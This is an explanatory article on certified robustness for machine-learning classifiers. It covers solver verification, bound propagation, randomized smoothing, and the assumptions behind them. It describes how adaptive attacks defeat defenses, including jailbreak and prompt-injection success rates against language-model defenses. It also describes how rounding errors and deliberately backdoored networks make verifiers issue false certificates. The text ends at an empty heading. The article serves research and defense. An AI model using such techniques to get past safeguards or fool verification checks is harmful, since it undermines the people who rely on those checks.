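# When provable defenses fail because their assumptions do not match real attackers

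## What does a provable defense prove, and what does it assume?

A provable defense is a method of protecting a machine-learning system that comes with a proof that no attack of a stated kind can succeed if certain assumptions hold. Most research on these defenses concerns classifiers, which are models that sort inputs such as images into classes. It responds to the fact that someone can often make a good classifier give the wrong answer by altering an image too slightly for a person to notice. The altered input is called an adversarial example.

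Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the systematic study of the problem to two groups working independently in the early 2010s. Battista Biggio and colleagues showed that an attacker could evade both neural networks and an older type of classifier, the support vector machine, by treating the search for a harmful change as a minimization problem. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same fragility in deep image classifiers and gave adversarial examples their name. They also offered a first explanation, that each operation in a deep network's chain can amplify a disturbance. The bounds they computed on this amplification were very large. Random noise seldom flips a prediction unless it is large, so ordinary testing misses the problem. An attacker looks for the worst small change, which takes little computation to find.

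A threat model defines what counts as an attack by stating what an attacker may know, change and want. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes the usual one. The attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, and may move the input by less than a fixed distance. Researchers measure that distance in one of three ways. The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of the changes to all the pixels, the ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. For example, an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every pixel value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255.

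### Surviving tests and having a proof

The best-known defense without a proof is adversarial training. For each training example, the procedure searches for the most damaging change within the allowed distance, then teaches the model to classify the changed version correctly. Brau and colleagues explain that because this search is only approximate, training minimizes a value lower than the true worst-case loss, and nobody knows how much lower. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that for any single prediction of such a model, one can report only that a specific attack failed to find an adversarial example.

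A model's true robustness lies between the estimate from attacks and the estimate from proofs. Attacks tend to overestimate it because they can miss inputs that would fool the model, while proofs tend to underestimate it because the proof method can be too crude to confirm robustness that exists.

A model can therefore be robust without anyone being able to prove it. It can also be certifiable without being robust, which Brau and colleagues illustrate with a linear classifier, a model that draws a flat boundary between two classes. One can always calculate the exact distance from any input to that boundary, but the distances are tiny if the inputs sit close to it.

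### The property

The standard robustness property is short. For a classifier f, an input x and a radius r:

> for all x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x)

A proof of this statement for one input is a certificate. The inputs x′ that it covers form the certified region, and r is the certified radius. Researchers usually restate the property in terms of the scores a classifier gives each class. The classifier picks the class with the highest score, so its prediction is stable if that class outscores every other class throughout the region. Proving robustness then means finding the smallest lead it has over any other class in the region, or at least showing that this lead is above zero.

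A verifier is a program that attempts this proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the two standard criteria for judging one. A verifier is sound if the property is true whenever the program returns "true", and complete if the program returns "true" whenever the property is true. Either criterion is easy to meet alone. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that runs an attack and returns "true" when the attack finds no adversarial example is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out, because the attack cannot find one if none exists. Soundness is the criterion that matters for security, since an incomplete verifier only fails to certify some cases where the property is true.

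*Getting a-Round Guarantees* (Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, 2022) applies the same terms to radii. A certified radius is sound if no input within it changes the prediction, and complete if every larger radius contains an input that does. Papers mostly report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that are classified correctly and certified at a chosen radius.

### Complete verification by solver

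The first way to establish the property is to translate the whole network into constraints and give them to a general-purpose solver. Most of these networks use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Each ReLU therefore has two cases and is linear in each. The solver searches the region for an input that satisfies all the constraints and for which a rival class scores highest. Any such input is an adversarial example, and the property holds if the solver shows that none exists.

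The problem is difficult because there are so many cases. A hundred neurons that could each fall on either side of zero allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ combinations. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. Practical tools use branch and bound. They compute a rough bound on the lead, and if it is inconclusive, they pick a neuron, split the problem into that neuron's two cases, and compute a new bound for each.

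These tools have improved a good deal but still have trouble with networks that are small by current standards. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one benchmark of six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify. The competition's winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 properties and ran out of time on 2,994 of them, about 5%. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the best certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 was 66.04%, for a network with an ordinary accuracy of 83.54%. At 8/255, the best certified accuracy was 35.49%.

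One comparison in those results shows how a verifier's limits can be mistaken for a model's. At 2/255, a wider version of the network had better ordinary accuracy (85.37%) but worse certified accuracy (60.28%) than the narrower one. The verifier also timed out on 14.33% of the wider network's properties, against 6.58% for the narrower network, so some of the predictions it didn't certify may still be stable.

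### Bound propagation

Bound propagation gives up completeness for speed. Instead of asking which exact outputs are possible, the program carries a range of possible values through the network layer by layer. In the simplest version, interval bound propagation, each number has a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For a layer with weights W and offset b, the new limits are:

> lower = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
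> upper = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

Here W⁺ keeps the positive weights and sets the rest to zero, and W⁻ does the same for the negative weights. The rule pairs each weight with whichever end of the range gives the worst case. A ReLU then replaces any negative limit with zero.

A simple example is a classifier that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, computes the score x₁ − x₂, and answers with its sign. The original input is (1.0, 0.5), and an attacker may change each number by up to 0.1, so x₁ lies in [0.9, 1.1] and x₂ in [0.4, 0.6]. The lowest possible score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the highest is 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7. The whole range is positive, so no permitted change can flip the sign, and this calculation is a complete certificate for this input.

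With a second layer, interval propagation can fail to certify a region where the score never changes sign. Suppose the network first computes a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂, passes both through a ReLU, and then uses b − a − 0.7 as its score. Both numbers are positive throughout the region, so the score equals 2x₂ − 0.7 and stays between 0.1 and 0.5. Interval propagation tracks the ranges of a and b separately, with a in [0.3, 0.7] and b in [1.3, 1.7]. Its lower limit for the score is therefore 1.3 − 0.7 − 0.7 = −0.1, so it cannot certify the region. This limit combines the smallest b with the largest a, which no single input produces. The method is sound but incomplete, and its bounds tend to get looser with every layer.

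Tighter versions carry linear expressions instead of numbers, so x₁ cancels in the example above. When a ReLU's input ranges from a negative limit l to a positive limit u, they bound its output below by zero and by the input, and above by the line u(input − l)/(u − l). Li and colleagues still found that in networks deeper than about ten layers, the looseness accumulated across layers until the bounds gave no useful certificate. Much of the progress has come from training networks so that their bounds stay tight, and from combining the two approaches described so far. The best tools in the 2026 competition run linear bound propagation on GPUs inside a branch-and-bound search.

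A related approach builds the bound into the network. The designer constrains every layer so that the whole network cannot amplify a change to its input by more than a known factor L, its Lipschitz constant. Dividing the winning class's lead by L√2 then gives a certified ℓ2 radius, which requires only one run of the model. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends the idea to models with a billion parameters. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are still harder to certify this way because their attention layers have no such constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of older image networks.

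### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing builds a new classifier, g, from any classifier f without analyzing the network. The guarantee applies only to g, which adds random Gaussian noise to the input many times, runs f on each noisy copy and returns the class with the most votes.

Cohen and colleagues proved the tightest possible form of it for Gaussian noise. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and p a lower bound on the probability that f returns the winning class on a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the vote cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

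> R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: it converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and R is about 1.16. For a sense of scale, Cohen and colleagues note that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 is enough to move one pixel value by the full 255 steps, or a thousand of them by 8 steps each.

When an attacker shifts the input by a distance s, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all the classifiers that give the winning class a probability of at least p at the original point, the worst at the new point is a linear one whose boundary lies at right angles to the shift. It still gives the winning class a probability of Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ). In the example, the winner keeps at least 63% of the vote after a shift of 1.0, and in the worst case the vote is tied at 1.16. The proof holds whatever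 happens inside f, which is why smoothing was the first certified defense to work on ImageNet, a standard collection of full-size photographs. Cohen and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 49% there at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, with an ordinary accuracy of 67%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports the highest certified accuracies of its time, using an image-generating model to remove the noise from each copy before classifying it.

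Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower confidence limit on its probability. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Because the certificate relies on an estimate, it can be wrong, and they set the chance of that at no more than 0.1%.

*LipNeXt* treats that chance as disqualifying for security-critical uses and adds that lowering it would require far more samples. Whether the chance is disqualifying depends on the use, but the claim about samples looks overstated. In the best case, where every noisy copy receives the same label, the formula for the confidence limit implies that cutting the error chance from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for a given radius. The amount of computation is a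 more persistent problem. Delattre and Cao (2025), in *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, still put the requirement at 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the model per input.

### Five classes of assumption

All three methods end in the same kind of statement, that for this f, at this x, nothing within r changes the output. Anyone who relies on that statement to keep a real system safe also relies on assumptions about the property, the attacker, the computation, the tool and the origin of the model.

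A certificate proves that a model's prediction is stable near an input x, which may not be the property the user cares about. The formula compares f(x′) with f(x), never with the true label, so a model that is confidently wrong at x can be certified to stay wrong nearby. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe an extreme case, a classifier that returns the same class with the same confidence for every input. It would receive a certificate everywhere and be useless. This gap is easy to miss because certified accuracy counts only correct predictions, which researchers can identify using the labels of a test set. A system in use has no such labels, so its certificates establish only stability.

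A provable defense assumes that real attackers will stay within the permitted changes. Rotating an image slightly may alter nearly every pixel value, and a certificate for small pixel changes is unlikely to cover it. Even switching to another measure of distance can greatly weaken a certificate. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, so by the conversion Cullen and colleagues give, the ℓ2 radius of 1.16 from the smoothing example covers every ℓ∞ change only up to 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003. That is less than one step on the 255-step scale. For text, it is hard even to define the permitted changes because, as Delattre and Cao observe, there is no clear notion of a small change to a prompt.

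A provable defense also assumes that the program users run behaves like the mathematical function in the proof. The program runs in a deployment environment, meaning the hardware, software, number format and order of operations, and rounding alone makes its results differ from the function's. Szász and colleagues prove that a verifier that is sound for the function can be unsound for the program.

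The verifier, the tool that issues the certificate, must also be correct, but it is software and may contain bugs. For that reason, the 2026 competition included a set of 100 problems with known answers, half of them satisfiable and half not. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools had at least one result that the organizers counted as incorrect, a category that included missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. The tool with by far the most errors had 955, many of them caused by a late bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples.

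The last assumption is that nobody has tampered with the training data or the weights. A proof about a fixed set of weights does not show who chose them. The smoothing theorem, for example, holds for any f, including one with a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger.

### Two kinds of failure

When one of these assumptions is wrong, the defense can fail in two ways. The claim may be false for the running system, so that an input inside the certified region changes the output. Or the claim may be true but not cover what the attacker did.

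The two-input classifier from earlier illustrates both. At (1.0, 0.5) its true ℓ∞ radius is just under 0.25, because moving both numbers by 0.25 in opposite directions brings the score to zero. Suppose a bug makes the verifier report a radius of 0.3. An attacker who moves each number by 0.27 reaches (0.73, 0.77), where the score is −0.04. This input lies inside the reported region and the answer has flipped, so the claim was false. Now suppose the verifier correctly reports 0.1, and the attacker raises the second number from 0.5 to 1.1. The answer flips again, but the certificate remains true because it covers only changes of up to 0.1 in each number.

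Errors in the computation or the tool produce false claims. A poorly chosen property or an unrealistic threat model usually leaves the claim true but irrelevant to real attacks. For example, a spoofed certificate is valid for the input the verifier received, but the attacker had already altered that input. Tampering with the model at its source can lead to either result. An ordinary backdoor whose trigger lies outside the certified region leaves the certificates true. Szász and colleagues, however, built networks with backdoors that respond to the deployment environment, so a proof about the mathematical function is false for the program that runs.

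With smoothing, a wrong certificate within the stated 0.1% allowance is not a failure of either kind, because the guarantee permits it. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius can bring the vote close to a tie, and the practical version of the classifier will then often return no answer. The theorem about g still holds in that case, but a user who needed an answer doesn't get one.

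If a defense's claim is false, better arithmetic or a corrected program can fix it without changing the property being proved. A true claim that misses the attack needs a different property or a wider threat model, and often a new proof technique. Cullen and colleagues consider this second case dangerous in itself, because the word "guarantee" may persuade users to drop their other protections. They infer this from how researchers present certificates, not from a study of what users do. They also accept that the prediction will hold against an attacker who stays within the certified bound.

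## Why were proofs sought, and do adaptive attacks defeat them too?

Researchers began to look for proofs partly because defenses without them kept failing. A new defense would do well in its inventors' tests, but most of the protection would disappear under an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the specific defense.

### Defenses for image classifiers

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. None came with a proof, but their inventors claimed they would withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Such an attacker normally relies on the model's gradient, which shows how the model's error would change with each input value. Seven of the defenses made the gradient missing, random or numerically useless, an effect Athalye and colleagues named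 obfuscated gradients. Standard attacks then failed to find adversarial examples that still existed.

Athalye and colleagues found ways around the problem and defeated six of the seven defenses completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the threat model that each defense's inventors had chosen. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six and to 55% for the seventh. These figures leave out the adversarial training that some of the inventors had added. The other two of the nine defenses were forms of adversarial training. One kept an accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict its inventors' claims.

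The same work lists signs that a defense did well in a test only because the attack was weak. For example, an attacker who may change an image without any limit should always succeed. If the attack sometimes fails even then, it isn't working properly.

Testing habits improved quickly after that. Almost no new defenses were tested against adaptive attacks in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020, according to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They examined thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences and defeated all of them, even though almost all the inventors had run their own adaptive attacks. Most of the defenses added no robustness. The inventors had often reused an attack built for an older defense without adapting it to their own.

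Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen defenses they tested, but they chose defenses that illustrated different ideas, so the result is not a failure rate for the whole field. They did not choose the defenses based on whether the attacks succeeded, and the inventors of all but one agreed that the attacks worked. No single strategy would have defeated all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive testing. If so, a defense's test score depends heavily on the tester's skill.

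### Defenses for language models

The pattern repeated with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve defenses against two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, text the model reads during a task, such as an email, diverts it from what the user asked for. For each defense, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, gave it plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand. They also held an online contest in which more than 500 people tried to get past some of the defenses.

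The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defenses, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Two defenses that add instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. The MELON defense relies on a hidden prompt that the attacker is not supposed to know. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of that prompt and 95% of the time with full knowledge of the defense, so secrecy gave little protection. On a selected set of scenarios, human contestants collectively succeeded in every one, while an automated attack succeeded in 69%.

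Several studies from 2026 report lower success rates, but still find that fixed attacks understate the danger. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), the best fixed attack on each defense succeeded 21.7% of the time on average against one small model, and the best adaptive attack succeeded 41.8% of the time. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers ten defenses and uses an adaptive attack designed to use few resources. One defense, a filter called PIGuard, blocked every fixed attack but let the adaptive attack through 28.0% of the time. Nasr and colleagues had reached 71% against the same filter. The two tests differ in more than the attacker, but with results ranging from 0% to 71%, a single score is a poor measure of the filter itself.

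*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) tests attacking models of increasing general ability, up to Google's Gemini 4 Argon, against the same defending models, and finds that the defenders become less resistant as the attacker gets stronger. A defense that passes its tests this year may therefore fail next year even if it hasn't changed.

Some defenses did hold up against adaptive attacks. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes more than 20,000 adaptive attacks on nine setups, most of them aimed at making a model reveal secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each reply before the user saw it, held up, letting no secret through in 15,000 attacks. *AutoDojo* likewise found that some defenses still gave protection, especially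 those that control the system around the model. These results are encouraging, but they come from tests and don't prove that the defenses will stop every attack.

### What adapting gains against a certificate

When an attack fails, either the defense is strong or the attack is weak, and the test alone cannot show which. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a defense against prompt injection, met this problem when it tried an existing adaptive attack on that defense. In most setups the attack never succeeded, so it had no successes to learn from and could not improve. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness and limits its claims to fixed attacks. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defender has to show that there is no way through, while an attacker needs to find only one.

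A certificate does show that, within its region. Suppose testers try k attacks, A₁ to Aₖ, each of which turns the input x into some altered input. What they learn and what a certificate proves are different statements:

> test: f(x′) = f(x) for x′ = A₁(x), …, Aₖ(x)
> certificate: f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ r

An adaptive attacker may study the weights, the defense and the proof, but the certificate already covers every x′ they could choose within distance r. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes a verified network as robust to any attack in the region. Randomized smoothing is a partial exception, because an attacker who can request thousands of its certificates might eventually get one of the rare faulty ones.

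For a fixed model, measured accuracy under attack can only fall as attacks improve, whereas better verifiers can only raise certified accuracy. If an attack succeeds against a certified defense, and the cause is not the error probability that randomized smoothing allows, then the attack went outside the threat model or some other assumption was false. An attacker adapting to a provable defense therefore has to study its assumptions.

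### What a proof costs

Certified models are less accurate than models whose robustness has only been tested with attacks, and their certificates usually cover small changes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) gives the best attack-tested results from RobustBench, a public ranking whose newest models date from 2024. The certified results below come from the 2026 verification competition, *LipNeXt*, and *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026), which uses a form of smoothing.

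| Images | Permitted change | Evidence | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | attacks | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | verifier | 35.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | attacks | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | Lipschitz bound | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.75 | smoothing | 44.3% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | attacks | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Lipschitz bound | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.5 | smoothing | 32.7% |

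Only the first two rows allow exactly the same changes, and they differ by about 40 percentage points. But they describe different networks, and some of the gap may reflect the verifier's limits.

The ImageNet rows are harder to compare. An attacker who shifts all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255 moves it an ℓ2 distance of about 6.1, far beyond either certified radius. The ℓ2 certificates, however, cover large changes to a few pixels, which the ℓ∞ limit excludes.

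Certified models are also less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel puts the best ordinary models at 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet. The most robust attack-tested models in the ℓ∞ rows reach 93.6% and 78.80%, so robustness lowers accuracy even without a proof. The competition's best certified network at 2/255 reached only 83.54% on CIFAR-10, with a quarter of the change permitted for the attack-tested model. On ImageNet, *LipNeXt* reaches 57.0% when trained for a radius of 0.14 and 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1.0. Developers therefore have to decide before training how much accuracy to give up for a larger certified region.

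Provable defenses lose ordinary accuracy largely because of how the networks are trained. De Palma notes that verifiers cannot certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time. Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss rather than the loss under attack. This makes the networks easy to verify but severely restricts them. Crude interval bounds work better for this training than tighter bounds, apparently because tighter bounds make the training objective less smooth and harder to minimize.

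The best current methods mix the two losses:

> training loss = (1 − α) × loss under attack + α × upper bound on the loss

Setting α to 0 gives adversarial training, and setting it to 1 gives pure certified training. De Palma also trains the certified network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained one. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train it to imitate the other network's outputs instead, which raises certified accuracy by up to 5.40 percentage points over imitating features.

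Certified models do seem to be giving up less ordinary accuracy in some settings. With extra computer-generated training images, the largest CIFAR-10 version of *LipNeXt* has an ordinary accuracy of 92.7%, close to that of the best attack-tested models. Its certified accuracy is 81.7% at a small ℓ2 radius of 0.14 but drops to 55.8%, the figure in the table, at a radius of 0.42.

### Problems that are hard to state

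All of these figures depend on a precise question, such as whether the predicted class changes when no pixel value moves by more than 8/255. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models has lost this advantage. Its coauthors include Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, who also worked on several of the attack studies above.

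Rando and colleagues argue, in part, that developers want to prevent harmful text but have no formal definition of "harmful". Attacks on language models also have no natural limit. For images, limiting the attacker to small pixel changes makes sense because the picture should still show the same thing. A harmful answer is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually allow any prompt, and some also let the attacker retrain the model. Yet some successes are trivial, such as getting a model to repeat a harmful sentence that the user has just typed. Rando and colleagues see "little hope" of principled defenses without a defined failure and a bounded set of inputs. A certificate needs both, so anyone certifying a language model has to choose a bound first.

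Evaluation has become harder too. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, and an attack may also fool the judge. A defense that uses the same judge to block harmful answers would automatically get a perfect score. Companies also update their models without notice, so two teams may unknowingly test different systems.

Rando and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers think jailbreaks may be conceptually simpler than image attacks, because the model only has to avoid one kind of behavior in every context, while a classifier must still output each class when that class is correct. Others think layers of imperfect protection may be enough in practice. Rando and colleagues recommend more work on narrow, formal subproblems, but accept that demonstrations of real harm are useful even when nobody can define the harm exactly.

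This argument applies better to jailbreaks than to some other problems with language models. Whether a reply contains a particular stored password, for example, is a precise question that ordinary code can answer. That may be part of why the output filter did so well in the 2026 tests. Such a check doesn't help with requests for dangerous advice, where it is hard to decide which answers count as failures.

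### When many defenses share an assumption

In the doctoral thesis *Assumption Stress-Testing for Machine Learning Security* (University of Waterloo, 2026), Kassis argues that the critical failures in this field come more from flawed assumptions behind whole approaches than from weaknesses in individual models. Kassis identifies what a type of defense assumes, then designs a worst case that violates that assumption. After applying this method to voice authentication, image watermarks and a leading approach to stopping adversarial examples, Kassis concludes that one false assumption can defeat an entire class of defenses, however well each one is built.

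Earlier results partly support this thesis. The seven defenses with obfuscated gradients worked in different ways, but all relied on the attacker needing a usable gradient, and all failed at least partly when attackers turned out not to need one. The thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues studied fit the thesis less well, because no single strategy would have defeated them all.

Inventors of provable defenses must state at least their mathematical assumptions, so other people can check them. But many of these defenses share the same assumptions. Proofs that use methods as different as solvers, bound propagation and Lipschitz bounds commonly ignore rounding, which affects almost every network in use.

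## Can rounding errors break a verified network?

Rounding comes from the way computers store numbers. Most programs use floating point, a binary version of scientific notation in which each number has a sign, a fixed count of significant digits and an exponent that sets its scale. Networks often run in single precision, which keeps 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal ones. If the exact result of a calculation needs more digits, the computer normally rounds it to the nearest number that fits.

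| Format | Significant binary digits | Largest relative error per operation | First whole number it cannot store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half precision (16 bits) | 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 2,049 |
| Single precision (32 bits) | 24 | 1 in 17 million | 16,777,217 |
| Double precision (64 bits) | 53 | 1 in 9 quadrillion | 9,007,199,254,740,993 |

An error of one part in 17 million is usually harmless, but it can swallow a whole term when a program adds numbers of very different sizes. Single precision can store 2²⁴ but not 2²⁴ + 1, which it rounds back down to 2²⁴. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

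> (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ = 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ = 0
> (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both sums equal 1.

Neural networks mostly compute long sums. A neuron connected to every value of a CIFAR-10 image adds 3,072 products, and a graphics processor splits such a sum into parts that it computes simultaneously. The split depends on the hardware and software, and even ten numbers can be added two at a time in more than 34 million ways. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check a network's calculations when they cannot be repeated exactly, names reordered sums, merged operations and changes in scheduling as reasons why results vary in deployed systems.

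*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists several leading verification tools that ignore rounding and assume exact real arithmetic, both for the network and for their own calculations. They include α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verification competition. Either assumption can make a certificate false, because rounding may cause the verifier to miscalculate a bound or the network to produce an output that the exact function never would.

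### Rounding inside the verifier

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) made the first systematic attempt to use rounding errors to refute a verifier's claims. They mainly targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier built on a commercial solver. The solver calculates in double precision and the networks ran in single precision, so neither matched the exact arithmetic the proof assumes.

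The attack relies on borderline inputs, and Jia and Rinard prove that almost every network has some. They move gradually from an input that the network classifies robustly to one that it puts in a different class. Along the way, the smallest lead of the first input's class in the region around the current input changes continuously from positive to negative, so for some inputs it is positive but arbitrarily close to zero. The network is robust at those inputs in exact arithmetic, but a tiny rounding error can change the prediction.

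They took 32 verifiably robust test images from each of two datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, which contains handwritten digits. They dimmed each image until MIPVerify only just declared it robust, then searched the certified region for an adversarial example. They repeated the search for five software implementations of the same network layer, for a total of 320 cases.

The search succeeded in 82 of them, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. In 18 cases, the input that the verifier considered closest to failing already failed when the real network ran. The Winograd method, which is faster than the other four routines but has larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes, half of the cases that used it. A user could therefore invalidate a network's certificate by switching to a faster routine, even without changing the weights.

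CROWN, an incomplete verifier based on bound propagation, did better on the same inputs. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and none of the dimmed ones. Its bounds are loose, so it certifies an input only if the lead is well above zero, and here that slack was larger than the rounding errors. But when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves, CROWN certified it even though all five routines produced adversarial examples for it. Verifiers like CROWN save time by merging some layers before the analysis, and the merged layers are mathematically equivalent to the originals but round differently.

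Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, caused a much larger failure in MIPVerify by supplying the network to be verified. Their networks contained a switch whose position depended on whether a rounding error occurred. The solver's arithmetic lost a term that the running network kept, much as in the 2²⁴ example, so the solver analyzed a network with the switch in the wrong position. They added such a switch to a digit classifier so that a faint change to any image could alter the prediction. All of the test images were then misclassified or vulnerable within an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same figure as for the original network.

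Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defense against this particular attack: change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion before verification. This barely affects ordinary networks, and the digit classifier kept its accuracy of 98.11% and its 4.38% error figure. But the switch depends on large quantities canceling exactly, which the noise prevents. About half the time, this permanently disables the hidden behavior. Otherwise the behavior survives but the verifier can detect it, and in one such test MIPVerify exposed it on 98.3% of the images. If an inspector approves the altered network rather than the original, the approval is valid in both cases. The researchers expect that other numerical attacks would get around this defense.

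Jin and colleagues went further in one respect, by attacking unaltered test images and, in most of their experiments, unmodified models. The simplest case is a linear classifier with weights w and offset b, whose exact certified radius is:

> R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖

If rounding makes the computed radius slightly too large, adversarial examples may exist between the true radius and the computed one. To find them, the attack moves straight toward the nearest point of the decision boundary and then tries many neighboring floating-point values.

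Calculating the distance between the original and altered inputs also introduces rounding errors. Jin and colleagues therefore use two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if the distance calculated by ordinary software is within the certified radius. In the strong model, an upper limit on the true distance must be within the radius, so the altered input is certain to lie inside it.

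| Target | Success, weak model | Success, strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | over 50% | about 5% |
| Linear support vector machines, best of 45 | 23.24% | 0.16% |
| Neural network, solver-based verifier | 15.83% | not tested |
| Very small neural network, β-CROWN | 2.6% | not tested |
| Randomized smoothing, best result | 21.11% | not tested |

Attacks succeed much less often in the strong model, but only those successes are certain to disprove the certificate as a mathematical statement. In the weak model, the software may wrongly place some altered inputs inside the radius when they lie just outside it. That would still be a problem for a system that relies on the software's answer. The neural network results are also limited because Jin and colleagues first found an adversarial example and then tested whether the verifier would certify the distance to it. The 15.83%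 figure is therefore the verifier's error rate in the hardest possible case, not the share of false certificates that a user would meet in practice.

Subtracting the same small safety margin from every radius does not protect all models, because the rounding error depends on how large the numbers are and how many operations the computation uses. In one example with very large inputs, Jin and colleagues found an error of about 1,000 in the radius. They also constructed cases in which an attack succeeded even after they subtracted 0.1 from the radius. Jia and Rinard reject the same idea for solver-based verifiers, where a user might check a radius of 0.1 and claim only 0.09999. A margin is safe only if someone has calculated how large the error can get.

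### False certificates from randomized smoothing

Rounding errors can also invalidate the guarantees of randomized smoothing. Its theorem makes no assumptions about the network, but it does assume that the noise is truly Gaussian and that the program adds it exactly. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that certificates can be wrong when these assumptions fail. In the paper's simplest example, which has a single input value, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around a point, although the answer changed at a distance of about 0.82.

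The theorem works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap. A noisy copy of one could almost as easily have come from the other, so we can infer something about the vote on the second image from the vote on the first. Rounding removes much of this overlap, because the last digits of the rounded sum depend slightly on the pixel value to which the noise was added. The effect is small for a single value, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a mismatch in any one of them is enough to rule out the other image.

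Voráček and Hein estimate that a typical CIFAR-10 image has a neighbor, differing by at most 2/255 in any value, that could produce only about 2 in 10 million of the image's noisy copies. The usual sample of 100,000 noisy copies therefore most likely contains none that could have come from the neighbor. Without further assumptions about the network, the vote on those copies gives almost no information about the vote for the neighbor.

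They exploited this with a classifier that sorted CIFAR-10 images into two groups. Smoothing certified it at an ℓ2 radius of 3 on each of 1,000 test images, yet every image had an adversarial example at a distance of 1 or less. The procedure allows a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate, which is far too small to explain these errors, and the adversarial examples lie well inside the certified region.

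### Rounding inside the running network

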